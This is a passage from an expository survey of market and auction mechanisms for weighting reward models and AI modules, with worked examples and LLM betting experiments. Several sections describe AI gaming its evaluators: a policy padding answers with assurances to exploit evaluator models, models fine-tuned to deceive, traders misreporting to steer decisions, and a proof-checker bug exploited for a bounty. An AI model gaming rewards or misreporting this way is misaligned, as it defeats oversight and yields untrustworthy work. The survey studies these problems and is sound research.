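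The theorem is about plain averages, and a market can beat a plain average if the traders differ in their bias. Suppose nine reward models overrate long answers and a tenth does not. Averaging them always keeps nine tenths of the bias. A market can move money to the tenth model if the labelled comparisons include enough pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also point out that comparisons show only which answer people prefer, not by how much. A reward model can therefore fit its comparisons perfectly and still be far from the true reward, and bets on comparisons have the same limit.

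There is some evidence that reward models have different biases. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs in which one answer contained a deliberate hack, such as fake authority or polished writing over bad logic. On average, the models scored the honest answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of the pairs, but each had its own weaknesses. One hack removes necessary caveats from a legal answer. The model with the best overall record caught this 63 percent of the time, another caught it 77 percent, and a third, which ranked above the middle overall, caught it only 21 percent. A market with bets on these pairs could learn to give more weight to the models that catch missing caveats, but somebody first has to think of the hack and write the pairs.

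*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) comes closer to the situation a market would face. Rentschler and Roberts trained a small language model on school mathematics, using as the reward the log probability that an evaluator model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. The policy's accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 without it seeing any true answers. As training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to pad its solutions with assurances that the answer was the only logical one.

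Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log probabilities of four evaluators from different model families, one of which was the policy itself. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. This averaging rule is stricter than a market price. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the market price with equal wealth is 0.75, while the averaged logarithms correspond to a probability of 0.31. The policy still exploited the stricter rule by finding phrases that worked on most of the evaluators, so a market with no new settlements would almost certainly have failed too.

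### Settling bets on the policy's own answers

Rentschler and Roberts repaired the problem by putting the correct answer into a small share of the evaluation prompts. With answers in 10 percent of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training, and with 1 percent it slipped only slightly. They didn't use the known answers to reweight the evaluators, so the result supports auditing, which a market needs to settle bets, but not betting itself.

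In an audited market, the reward models bet on the answers that the policy is producing now. The developer then draws a small random sample of those answers, and human raters compare them with the reference. Bets on the sampled answers settle, and all other bets are void. The sample has to be random and drawn after the models bet, so that a reward model can't bet accurately only on the answers it predicts will be audited.

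Suppose the policy has found a hack. Nine of ten equally rich traders give the hacked answer a 0.9 chance of being preferred to the reference, and the tenth gives it 0.2. Careful raters prefer the reference every time. Each audit multiplies the tenth trader's wealth by eight relative to the others, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.8 and they gave it 0.1.

| Audits of the hacked answer | Tenth trader's share | Price of the hacked answer |
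|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 0.83 |
| 1 | 47 percent | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88 percent | 0.29 |
| 3 | 98 percent | 0.21 |

Even if the tenth trader began with only a thousandth of the money, four audits of hacked answers would give it a majority. Finding those answers is slow, because if the hack appears in 5 percent of answers and the developer audits 1 percent, the developer catches it once in 2,000 answers on average.

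The bound on the market's log loss is weaker when only some answers are audited. On the audited answers, the market still loses at most ln(1/w_i) more than trader i. If a random fraction a of the answers is audited, those answers account, on average, for a fraction a of the market's total excess loss, so the expected excess over all the answers is at most ln(1/w_i)/a. With ten traders of equal starting wealth and 1 percent audits, this bound is 230 nats. That is about 0.002 nats per answer over 100,000 answers, but 0.46 nats per answer over 500, which is too loose to be useful.

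Audits can't correct a hack that fools every trader, because no trader has bet correctly and can be paid. In that case the developer has to retrain the reward models on the audited comparisons or add a new reward model. Using a human verdict only to settle bets would be wasteful, since the developer can also give it to the policy as the reward for that answer. Rentschler and Roberts used known answers in roughly this way.

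### Nobody has run the experiment

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which reward models bet against one another, but several teams have built parts of such a market.

The closest work is *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, by Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026). It uses process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will end in a correct answer. These models give probabilities directly, and their bets can be settled by sampling continuations and counting the correct ones. Qiao and colleagues attached several reward models to one shared network and weighted each according to the probability it gave the observed counts, raised to a power. A power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and so the wealth update of a Kelly market, while a power of 1/2 gives the update that isoelastic traders with η = 2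 produce. The counts are unavailable for a new problem, so another network learns to predict the weights. A final step shifts the weights towards the models that give the lowest scores, to offset overestimation.

On four benchmarks of reasoning about images, the method's average Brier score was 0.173, compared with 0.209 for a standard process reward model. When used to pick the best of 16 solutions, the method reached 56.5 percent accuracy and the standard model reached 55.0. Replacing the Bayesian weights with equal ones, while keeping the tilt, lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points on each benchmark. Results varied by about that much between training seeds, but accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, so the Bayesian weights probably do give a small benefit.

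Other teams choose one reward model at a time instead of blending them. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program tries several options and learns from the results which to use more often. For each batch of prompts, the program picks one reward model to rank the policy's answers, and the policy trains on that ranking. Accuracy averaged 2.67 points higher across three reasoning datasets than with an ensemble of all the models' scores.

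The program credits a reward model when the policy's training loss is low, meaning that the policy easily learned to separate the answers ranked high from those ranked low. But the program doesn't check the ranking against human judgements. A reward model that always ranked the longer answer higher could do well because it would be very easy to learn from. In a market settled by human raters, it would lose money whenever they preferred the shorter answer.

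*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) refined the method by choosing a reward model for each pair of answers, starting from estimates of each model's strengths based on labelled data. With four reward models, the resulting policy won 63.2 percent of comparisons on a test of instruction-following, against 60.8 percent with a majority vote of the four and 61.9 percent with the best single one. The updates during training still used the policy's loss, because Wu and Lu consider it infeasible to collect human labels on a policy's answers in real time.

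They ran one check against human labels, replaying 2,939 labelled pairs as if a policy had just produced them. The router chose a reward model that agreed with the human label 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent without the updates during training, so nearly all the skill came from the labelled data collected beforehand. A market would update on human labels instead of training loss and might gain more from its updates, but nobody has measured this.

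*Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) uses human ratings. Its algorithm keeps one weight for a single AI judge and another for an ensemble, and multiplies them up or down as ratings arrive, within a fixed budget of human labels. It guarantees that regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the bound on regret per round falls only tenfold for every thousandfold increase in T. This design is the most like an audited market of all those covered here, although its judges place no bets.

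### Judgements that no event settles

Audits require a careful human who can tell which answer is better. There may be no such person for a long proof or a plan whose effects take decades to appear. Some designs reward forecasters without needing an observed outcome.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that settles on its own last forecast. Agents arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast, the market ends with some fixed probability. It then pays each agent except the last few according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, treating the final forecast as the truth. The last few get a flat fee because they are too close to the end to be scored fairly.

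Suppose the forecast stands at 0.5, an agent moves it to 0.7, and the final forecast is 0.8. The agent earns 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.17 nats. Moving it to 0.8 would have earned the maximum, 0.19. An agent therefore does best by giving the forecast it expects the market to reach. If it expects later agents to be honest and better informed, it should expect them to move the forecast towards the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by deviating while the others are honest. If every agent just repeats the previous forecast, they all earn nothing.

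The proof assumes that all agents start from the same prior beliefs, are risk-neutral, and have private evidence that is independent given the true answer. Reward models trained on the same raters' choices badly violate the last condition. If they all overrate confident answers, the final forecast does too, and it rewards the agents who moved the price the wrong way.

A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), is sceptical for a more basic reason. It calls a market that settles on its own price a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives the contracts a value. The review also discounts an apparent success, in which researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate and paid out on the final prices because the replications took too long. The market was correct for 75 percent of the findings, but the traders had believed that real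 outcomes would settle their bets. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show how accurate traders would be if they knew that the market's own prices would settle them.

Peer prediction works without a market and rewards each participant for answers that help predict other participants' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a third model, called the expert, to estimate the probability of one participant's answer before and after receiving another participant's answer. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the participant whose answer the expert received scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. Honest, informative answers should score well because they reveal something about the world, which also influences the other participants' answers.

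Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it on these rewards. The training restored most of the truthfulness it had lost, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. A model asked to judge the answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction has no access to the correct answers, but it kept working across size gaps of more than 100 times.

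Still, "honest" in their theorem means that a participant reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. If all the participants make the same mistake, their answers predict one another very well. So peer prediction is a defence against a model that misreports its answer when the models make different errors, but it is probably a poor way to decide which of several similar reward models judges quality best.

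### When people want different things

Raters sometimes disagree because they have different values, not because one of them made an error. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the usual training methods assume a single true reward behind noisy choices. When raters' values differ, fitting one reward model to all of them in effect combines their preferences using a voting rule that nobody has examined.

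A Kelly market can make this worse. Suppose 60 percent of people want blunt answers and 40 percent want gentle ones. Two traders start with equal money. One gives the blunt answer a 0.9 chance of being preferred and the other gives it 0.1. The first gains an average of 0.44 nats on the second per comparison, so after 20 comparisons the second typically has about 0.015 percent of the money. The price is then about 0.9, even though 40 percent of people still want gentle answers. A third trader that always gave the blunt answer 0.6 would beat them both and move the price to 0.6, the correct forecast. But that forecast wouldn't settle how a policy that must give one answer should treat the 40 percent.

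*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) preserves disagreement between people by fitting a weighted mixture of reward models to the fraction of people who prefer each answer. It adds the models one at a time, training each on what the mixture so far gets wrong. Like stacking, this method optimizes the blend rather than selecting the single best model.

If the number of raters shouldn't determine the shares either, the designer can fix them directly. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd's working paper for the Happier Lives Institute, defends this approach for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. His example is a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 percent in one that favours future generations. Lloyd holds that she should split the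 money between the two causes in the same proportions, and he observes that no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supports this simple answer. On his account, each theory owns a share of her resources proportional to her credence in it, and the theories may trade and make contracts with each other.

The approach suits reward models that stand for values, because it gives each one a share of the resources without needing a common unit to add up their scores, which moral theories and reward models both lack. The person or institution that sets the 60 percent share still has to answer the hard question of how to choose it. The two theories could still bet on how many lives a charity will save, but with money kept separate from their shares, since forecasting malaria deaths badly doesn't make a theory a worse account of what matters.

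## Modules that bid to decide what the system does

A bet on which answer a rater will prefer can be settled once the rater chooses. Bets on what a system should do are harder to settle, because the system takes only one action and nobody sees what the other actions would have led to.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed such bets in the 1990s. In *Policy Markets*, Hanson (1996) imagined contracts on whether there would be a war during the next presidential term. Some would count only if Clinton won the election and others only if he lost, so comparing the two prices would show whether traders thought war was more likely if he won or if he lost. Economists now call this a decision market. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) writes that organisations were reluctant to try the idea and that the first trials came only in the last few years.

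A decision market could also run an AI system made of modules. The ledger offers a contract on the success of each available action, and the system takes the action with the highest price. The ledger then cancels the bets on the other actions and returns the stakes.

### What cancelled bets leave out

Suppose a coding system can repair bugs by method A, which works 70 percent of the time, or method B, which works 90 percent of the time. Ten equally rich traders all estimate A's success rate correctly, but only one does so for B, and the other nine put it at 50 percent. The price of B is then 0.54, so the system uses A. Because the system never tries B, the ledger cancels the bets on it, and the trader who is right about B earns nothing from it, however many bugs come in. Four successful repairs with B would give that trader more than half the money and raise the price of B above 0.7. The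 bound on the market's log loss still holds, but only for the bets that settle, which are all about A.

A trader may also profit by steering the choice. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the market was already right about B. If the expert raises A's price to 70 percent and pushes B's price below that, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for correcting A's price, which is worth 0.022 nats on average under log scoring. The expert loses nothing by lying about B, since no one will find out how B would have done, but the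 project's chance of finishing on time falls from 80 to 70 percent.

The expert may even steer the decision towards an action that it knows the market overrates. In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, while the expert puts solar's chance at only 1/3. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for lowering the market's estimate of solar.

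Kelly bettors who are price takers wouldn't do this, because they ignore their own effect on the price. The chance that a bet will be cancelled doesn't affect their stakes either, since a cancelled bet leaves their wealth unchanged. But a module trained to increase its balance could easily learn to steer the decision. In the hiring example, a trader who reports honestly on A and bets everything against B would need about 22 percent of the money to change the decision. If the trader has less than that, the manager still hires B and the false bet settles, usually at a heavy loss.

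### Taking every action sometimes

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker picks the action that looks best, no scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal for every expert in the market. Chen and colleagues extended this to any decision rule that gives some action zero probability. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take, any given report earns both of them the same on average, so no payment can make each of them strictly prefer its own honest report.

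Their remedy is to take every action with a nonzero probability and to divide the score by that probability. If the manager hires A one time in ten, the expert's score for A is multiplied by ten when A gets the job. The two factors cancel, so the expert's expected score is the same as in two ordinary markets that both settle, and the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice. Random choice also ensures that the coding system sometimes tries the neglected method, B. The trader who is right about B gains an average of 0.37 nats on the others per trial and needs about six trials to catch up with them. If the system uses B for 5 percent of bugs, six trials take about 120 bugs.

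The drawback is that the system sometimes takes an action it predicts will be worse. Making such actions rarer raises the payments, and the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as their probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues admit that no manager could credibly promise to hire the slower developer occasionally. It is easier to bind a program to such a rule, but no developer should let it randomly try actions like deleting a customer's database.

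A similar conflict can arise even when every outcome is observed. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers an AI agent whose stated confidence determines whether it may act without approval. A scoring rule grades the agent's confidence on every task, but the agent also gains from being allowed to act, which distorts the confidence it reports.

### News that arrives before the choice

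Cancelled bets can distort prices even when traders are honest. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by Dynomight, gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 percent chance that it is heads. The market flips the coin with the higher price, pays 1 dollar per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds contracts on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but if traders will learn the truth about B before the market closes, a contract on B is worth nearly a dollar. If B always lands heads, the contract pays 1 dollar, and if not, B's price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. When someone ran this as a real market, traders bid B far above A.

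In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased, but attributes the bias to news that arrives after prices form and before someone decides. He recommends deciding right after trading and letting people who have the decision maker's information trade too. If the time of the decision is open, "wait" can be one of the options. This seems to solve the bias problem for a ledger of AI modules, which can compute its prices and act in the same instant, but it doesn't address steering.

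### Paying for results instead of forecasts

Another approach is to pay an adviser according to how well the chosen action turns out. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows why paying for accurate forecasts fails when the adviser also recommends the action. Under a Brier-type rule, the adviser can earn a perfect score by recommending an action that is certain to fail and forecasting that failure. The best action may have uncertain results and so earn a lower score, in which case the adviser recommends the certain failure.

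They prove that the payments that work amount to shares in the project, each worth, say, 1 dollar per unit of benefit to the decision maker. An adviser that owns shares has an incentive to recommend the best action. If the decision maker offers shares at a range of prices, the adviser buys until the price reaches what it expects a share to be worth, which reveals the expected benefit. No payment scheme can reliably reveal more, such as the chance of a particular outcome, without undermining the incentive to recommend the best action.

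With several advisers, the decision maker must also forbid short-selling, because an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to recommend actions that are likely to fail. A Kelly market can't forbid short-selling, since every contract on success needs someone to bet on failure.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers a way to keep paying for forecasts. Two or more experts compete for a fixed sum, so that one expert's gain is another's loss, and the decision maker acts on the most favourable forecast. In every equilibrium, this selects the best action without randomness. But every expert's expected score in equilibrium is zero, whereas the expert in the hiring example expects a profit because it knows something about A that the price doesn't reflect. A market is useful mainly when traders have private knowledge like this, so the result probably offers limited protection in such markets.

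### An auction among hypotheses

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an auction that makes the bidder responsible for the result. In each round, an agent chooses from a set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent gets advice from a list of hypotheses, which can be any programs that recommend an option and promise that it will yield a certain reward. Each round has four steps.

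1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis, winner or not, receives a small allowance.

Suppose two hypotheses have 1 dollar each. The first recommends action A and promises 0.70, which A always delivers. The second recommends action C and promises 0.95, but C delivers only 0.30. In the first round, the second hypothesis wins with a bid of 0.95, gets 0.30 back and is left with 0.35. In the second round it can bid only 0.35, so the first hypothesis wins, pays 0.70 and gets 0.70 back. The second hypothesis can't win again until its allowances raise its wealth above 0.70. It then wins with a bid of about 0.70, loses 0.40, and needs more allowances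 before it can win again.

The auction is one way to meet a standard of rational choice with two requirements. The first, no overestimation, is that the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. The second, coverage, applies to any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate. The agent may reject such a hypothesis forever only if it keeps testing it, by taking the option it recommends, and the total of rewards minus promises over those tests falls towards minus infinity.

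Both requirements are needed. If an agent didn't have to cover any hypotheses, it could always pick the worst option and still meet the other requirement by estimating that option's reward correctly. If it were allowed to overestimate, it could claim a reward of 1 every round, and no hypothesis could ever promise more.

### Why the allowance keeps every hypothesis tested

Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit over time, but the average amount the auction hands out per round must approach zero.

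If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent tests it infinitely often. Suppose instead that it wins only finitely many auctions. After its last win it never pays anything, so its allowances pile up until it has more than 1 dollar. Its wealth then no longer limits its bid, because no promise is above 1. The next time it promises more than the agent's estimate, it must win, which contradicts the assumption that it had already won for the last time.

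The tests also justify the rejections. A hypothesis's wealth is its total allowance plus its record, which is the rewards it has received minus the bids it has paid. When the agent rejects a hypothesis despite its higher promise, the hypothesis's wealth must be below 1. Since the allowance grows without limit, the record at these rejections must fall without limit.

No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance paid out. Averaged over rounds, that allowance goes to zero.

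These guarantees can take a very long time to matter. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n, a scheme that works even for an infinite list of hypotheses. If every hypothesis starts with nothing and must outbid a rival that bids $0.70, the third gets its first test after about 300 rounds, the fourth after about 41,000, and the fifth after about 22 million.

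A designer with a short list of modules can give each one a larger allowance. With ten modules and an allowance of 0.1/√n dollars each in round n, a module collects about 20 dollars over 10,000 rounds. A module that loses 0.40 per test gets about 50 tests, and the system loses 20 units of reward on them out of roughly 7,000. The agent's estimates can be too high by at most 0.02 a round on average.

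### What the auction achieves

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can run the auction in only slightly more time than the hypotheses need. If some option always guarantees a reward that an efficient program can identify, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. It also learns the value of options that are random, or that look random to a program with limited computing time. For example, one option might pay 1 or 0 according to a remote binary digit of π, while another pays a known amount that varies from round to round. A perfect Bayesian would compute the digit, which may be impossible in practice. The agent learns to choose the known amount when it is above one half and the digit when it is below.

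The theory also handles options whose value depends on the agent itself. Suppose option 1 always gives a reward of one half, while option 2 gives 1 if the agent's program would choose option 1, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all of this would also know its own choice, and would prefer the option it had not chosen. The auction only checks promises about the option taken and never estimates what the rejected option would have given. The agent learns to choose option 1.

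Two such agents playing each other can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee by itself. One such pattern is cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Others are much less attractive, so the theorem doesn't predict cooperation.

| | Kelly market | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| A trader submits | a probability for each outcome | an action and a promised reward |
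| The output reflects | every trader, in proportion to wealth | the highest bidder alone |
| Wealth changes by | multiplication, by probability over price | addition of the reward minus the bid |
| Money supply | fixed | grows with allowances and rewards, shrinks with bids |
| A ruined trader | never returns | returns when its allowance has built up |
| Settlement requires | the outcome of the event | the reward of the action taken |
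| Guarantee | log loss within ln(1/w_i) of any trader's, over any run | average reward, in the limit |

Giving a bankrupt trader more money distorts a Kelly market. The auction still needs to give its bidders an allowance, because the agent gets no evidence about a hypothesis it stops following.

Wealth also means something different in the auction, where it can't serve as a credence. A hypothesis whose promises are exactly right pays out as much as it takes in, so it gains only its allowance, while one that promises 0.60 and delivers 0.70 gains another 0.10 each time it wins. A large balance can also keep a hypothesis in the auction for a while after its promises become inaccurate. A hypothesis that earned 0.10 more than it bid in each of 500 rounds has gained 50 dollars, enough to lose 0.50 a round for 100 rounds after the world changes.

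The auction follows one hypothesis at a time, so it can't combine evidence spread across several modules. It also considers only the immediate reward, even if the action makes later choices worse. A designer could have Kelly bettors forecast the result of each action and use their combined forecast as the promise of one of the auction's hypotheses. The bettors would win or lose money only on actions the system took, but the allowance would ensure that a neglected action got tested.

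### Betting on mathematics

The auction was partly inspired by logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary Bayesian theory rules out such probabilities because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market, where a share in a claim pays 1 dollar if the claim is true. The prices can change every day while a separate process keeps proving theorems.

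The traders are all the trading strategies that a computer can run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. They don't need their own probabilities. If claim X implies claim Y, one trader might buy Y and sell X whenever X costs more than Y. Another might buy each new claim of a type that has so far always proved true. A market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no such trader can earn unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. If prices never came to reflect one of these patterns, the trader that exploits it could do this.

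*Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm that sets such prices. Each day it takes a growing list of traders, scales back any trade that could take a trader past its loss limit, and adds up the orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader can make at most a tiny profit, however the open claims turn out.

With a single claim, such a price exists because the rules require orders to change continuously with the price. For example, if the combined trader would buy 3 shares at 0.40 and sell 2 at 0.70, it orders nothing at some price in between, and the algorithm can choose that price. If the trader would buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at 1, where a share can't gain. For many claims at once, a fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist.

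The traders here are arbitrary strategies and the price isn't an average of anyone's beliefs, so this is not a Kelly market. Many claims never settle, so the theory values a trader's holdings under every outcome of the open claims that is still possible given what has been proved. The guarantee holds only in the limit, unlike the Kelly market's bound.

In return, the reasoner gains abilities that no fixed list of Bayesian hypotheses provides. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to predict theorems faster than the separate process proves them and comes to trust its own future reasoning. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, so the result mainly shows that such reasoning is possible.

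Oesterheld and colleagues explain that using the prices to estimate each option's reward and then taking the best option fails, because the prices for options that the agent doesn't take needn't be accurate. Decision markets have the same problem. Random choice would fix it, but Oesterheld and colleagues think that a theory of rationality shouldn't require an agent to randomise.

### Economies of modules

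Researchers built similar working systems long before these theories. In the 1990s, Eric Baum developed the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which small programs bid for control of the system. The winner pays the program that held control before it, acts, and then sells control to the next winner. Suppose one program buys control for 0.50 and sells it for 0.65, the next sells it for 0.85, and a third finishes the task and collects a reward of 1. Each earns a profit because its action made success more likely. A program whose action makes success less likely has to sell at a loss. Through these sales, programs that act early also earn part of the final reward, which the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues isn't designed to do.

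Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that an economy of initially random programs learned to solve almost all of a set of block-stacking puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high. The competing methods they tried could handle stacks of at most 8 blocks. The system's rules barred programs from creating money and gave all the income from control to the program that owned it.

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea a theoretical basis with an auction for control in which the best behaviour for the whole system is also an equilibrium among modules that each maximise their own earnings. The winner pays the runner-up's bid, so a module gains nothing by bidding less than its expected earnings. The paper's experiments suggested that a society of modules can adapt to a new task more efficiently than a single learner, because it can reuse some of its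 parts. The theorem doesn't guarantee that modules which learn by trial and error will reach this equilibrium, nor does it rule out worse equilibria.

The newest markets use language models to prove theorems. Mathematics suits them because a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can settle a claim within seconds. *Agora* (Ahuja, 2025) announced a play-money market built around a shared library of formal proofs. Agents hold assets whose value depends on how the library develops, which should reward results that others find useful. At launch all the traders were people, and language models were to join later.

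*Agent Hunt* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents translated algebraic topology into formal proofs. An agent that needed an intermediate result could state it and attach a bounty, and the others competed to prove it. The market therefore divided the work without a central plan, and a proof assistant checked every accepted proof. The bounties are payments for work, as in the Hayek machine, and don't produce a probability that a claim is true.

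Constantine, Pan and Ganesh's *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents* also uses profits and losses, rather than a hand-designed coordination scheme, to determine how communities of agents evolve. Their 2026 results are preliminary and concern whether this makes the communities more profitable. Higher profit would be weak evidence of better mathematics, because agents can also earn more by looking for easy bounties. Ahuja suggests comparing agents' profits on a common set of bounties, which would partly correct for this.

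Proof assistants have bugs too. In the discussion of Ahuja's announcement, one participant recalled an early proof market in which somebody used a bug in the checker to "prove" a hard theorem and collected a bitcoin. Ahuja replied that Agora's defences were still flimsy and that he was considering paying large sums to agents that catch such cheating.

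## Whether language models bet as the theory assumes

Wealth follows Bayes' rule only among traders that know their own probabilities and stake the Kelly amount on every question. A language model that manages its own balance may state a probability that its evidence doesn't support, or it may state a good one and then stake more or less than the Kelly amount. Recent experiments have found both failures, although one strong model stated nearly perfect probabilities when the task was simple enough.

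### A betting pool with exact answers

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, had copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 bet on three fair coin flips, which produce one of eight equally likely states. Each copy, or agent, received a private signal about some of the flips and gave a probability for each state. In the pool, each agent divided its money among the states in proportion to those probabilities, as in a Kelly market.

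Before running the tests, Qian published the predictions and the range of results that would count as confirming each one. The main prediction is that the difference between two agents' growth rates equals the difference in their information.

An agent's growth rate is the average logarithm of the factor by which its money changes each round. The price cancels when we compare two agents, so only their probabilities matter. An agent that gives state x the probability p(x) claims an amount of information equal to

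Σ p(x) ln(8p(x)),

averaged over the signals it might receive. An agent that knows one flip for certain puts 1/4 on each of four states, so it claims ln 2, or 0.69 nats. What the agent actually gains, compared with betting equally on every state, is

Σ t(x) ln(8p(x)),

where t(x) is the true chance of each state given the signal. If the agent reasons perfectly, p equals t and the two sums are the same. For exact Bayesians the law is therefore an identity, and no experiment could refute it. For a language model, the difference between the sums measures how far its confidence departs from what the evidence justifies.

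For example, suppose an agent sees one coin flip through a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time. If it assigns the sensor's reading a probability of 0.90, it claims 0.37 nats and gains 0.37 on average. If it assigns 0.99, it claims 0.64 nats but gains only 0.22 on average.

Qian tested four arrangements. In the first, each agent saw a different flip. In the second, each saw two flips, with some overlap between agents. In the third, two of the three agents saw the same flip. In the fourth, each saw a different flip through a 10 percent sensor. For every pair of agents, the difference in growth was within 0.046 nats of the difference in claimed information, just inside the limit of 0.05.

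This is weaker support than it sounds, because all the agents within each arrangement had equally good signals, so the law mostly predicted a difference of zero. The one clear exception was an agent with two flips that claimed 1.30 nats instead of the 1.39 its signal justified. The predicted difference from its rivals was 0.085 nats, and the measured difference was off by 0.046, more than half the predicted value. An agent that ignored its signal and gave every state a probability of 1/8 would also have obeyed the law, because it would have claimed nothing and gained nothing. The agents also placed no bets in this part of the experiment. Qian calculated their growth from the probabilities they stated, so the result can't show whether a model bets according to its beliefs.

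The stated probabilities are better evidence. For agents with noisy sensors, they gave 0.3681 nats, matching the exact answer to four decimal places. But Qian averaged up to 12 answers to get each set of probabilities, whereas a trader bets on one answer at a time. The prompt also gave the sensor's error rate, but nobody can tell a model how reliable its evidence about next month's interest rates is.

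### Forty rounds of live betting

Qian also ran live markets in which the agents chose their own bets for 40 rounds. Each round, an agent saw its signal, its wealth and the previous round's odds, and divided its money among the eight states. The first attempt failed because the model often reasoned past its output limit before writing a bet. The program could read only 36 percent of the bets and replaced the rest with equal bets on every state. Qian caught the fault through checks set in advance. The repeat run told the model to write its bet first, and every bet was readable.

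In one market, three agents saw the same flip through sensors that were wrong 0, 10 and 25 percent of the time. The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9 percent of the wealth in all five runs. The theory predicts a similar result. A perfect sensor gives 0.69 nats of information a round and the 10 percent sensor gives 0.37, so after 40 rounds the better-informed Kelly bettor should lead by about 13 nats, leaving its closest rival with about two millionths as much money.

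But agents that bet too much would have produced nearly the same result. An agent that stakes all its money every round on a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time has a 98.5 percent chance of going broke within 40 rounds. In one run, both agents with faulty sensors ended with zero. A Kelly bettor always keeps some money on every state it thinks possible, so these agents were probably staking too much, unless the program rounded tiny balances down to zero. The result therefore shows that money went to the best-informed agent, but not that the agents followed the Kelly rule.

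A second market gave two of its three agents identical signals, so those two should have finished with equal wealth. Qian's test required the difference between their shares to be within 10 percent of their average share in at least four of five runs. The market failed this test. The two agents' shares were equal in two runs, but they were 0.75 and 0.25 in another and 0.375 and 0.625 in a fourth.

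Qian's explanation is that a language model's answers vary randomly, so the twins sometimes bet differently on the same signal. If they bet everything on a few states, one differing bet can leave a twin with no money to bet again. Betting only a fraction of the Kelly amount would prevent that. But neither twin was at zero in the runs Qian reports, so a milder version of the explanation fits these figures better. One round of different bets can leave one twin with three times the other's money, and identical bets afterwards preserve that ratio.

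An uneven split between twins has little effect on the price, but it would mislead anyone who reads the balances as a record of skill.

The fifth run broke down because no agent had money on the state that occurred, so the pool had no winner to pay. Every agent's signal left four states possible, and a Kelly bettor would have bet on all four. All three agents must have bet on fewer states than their signals allowed.

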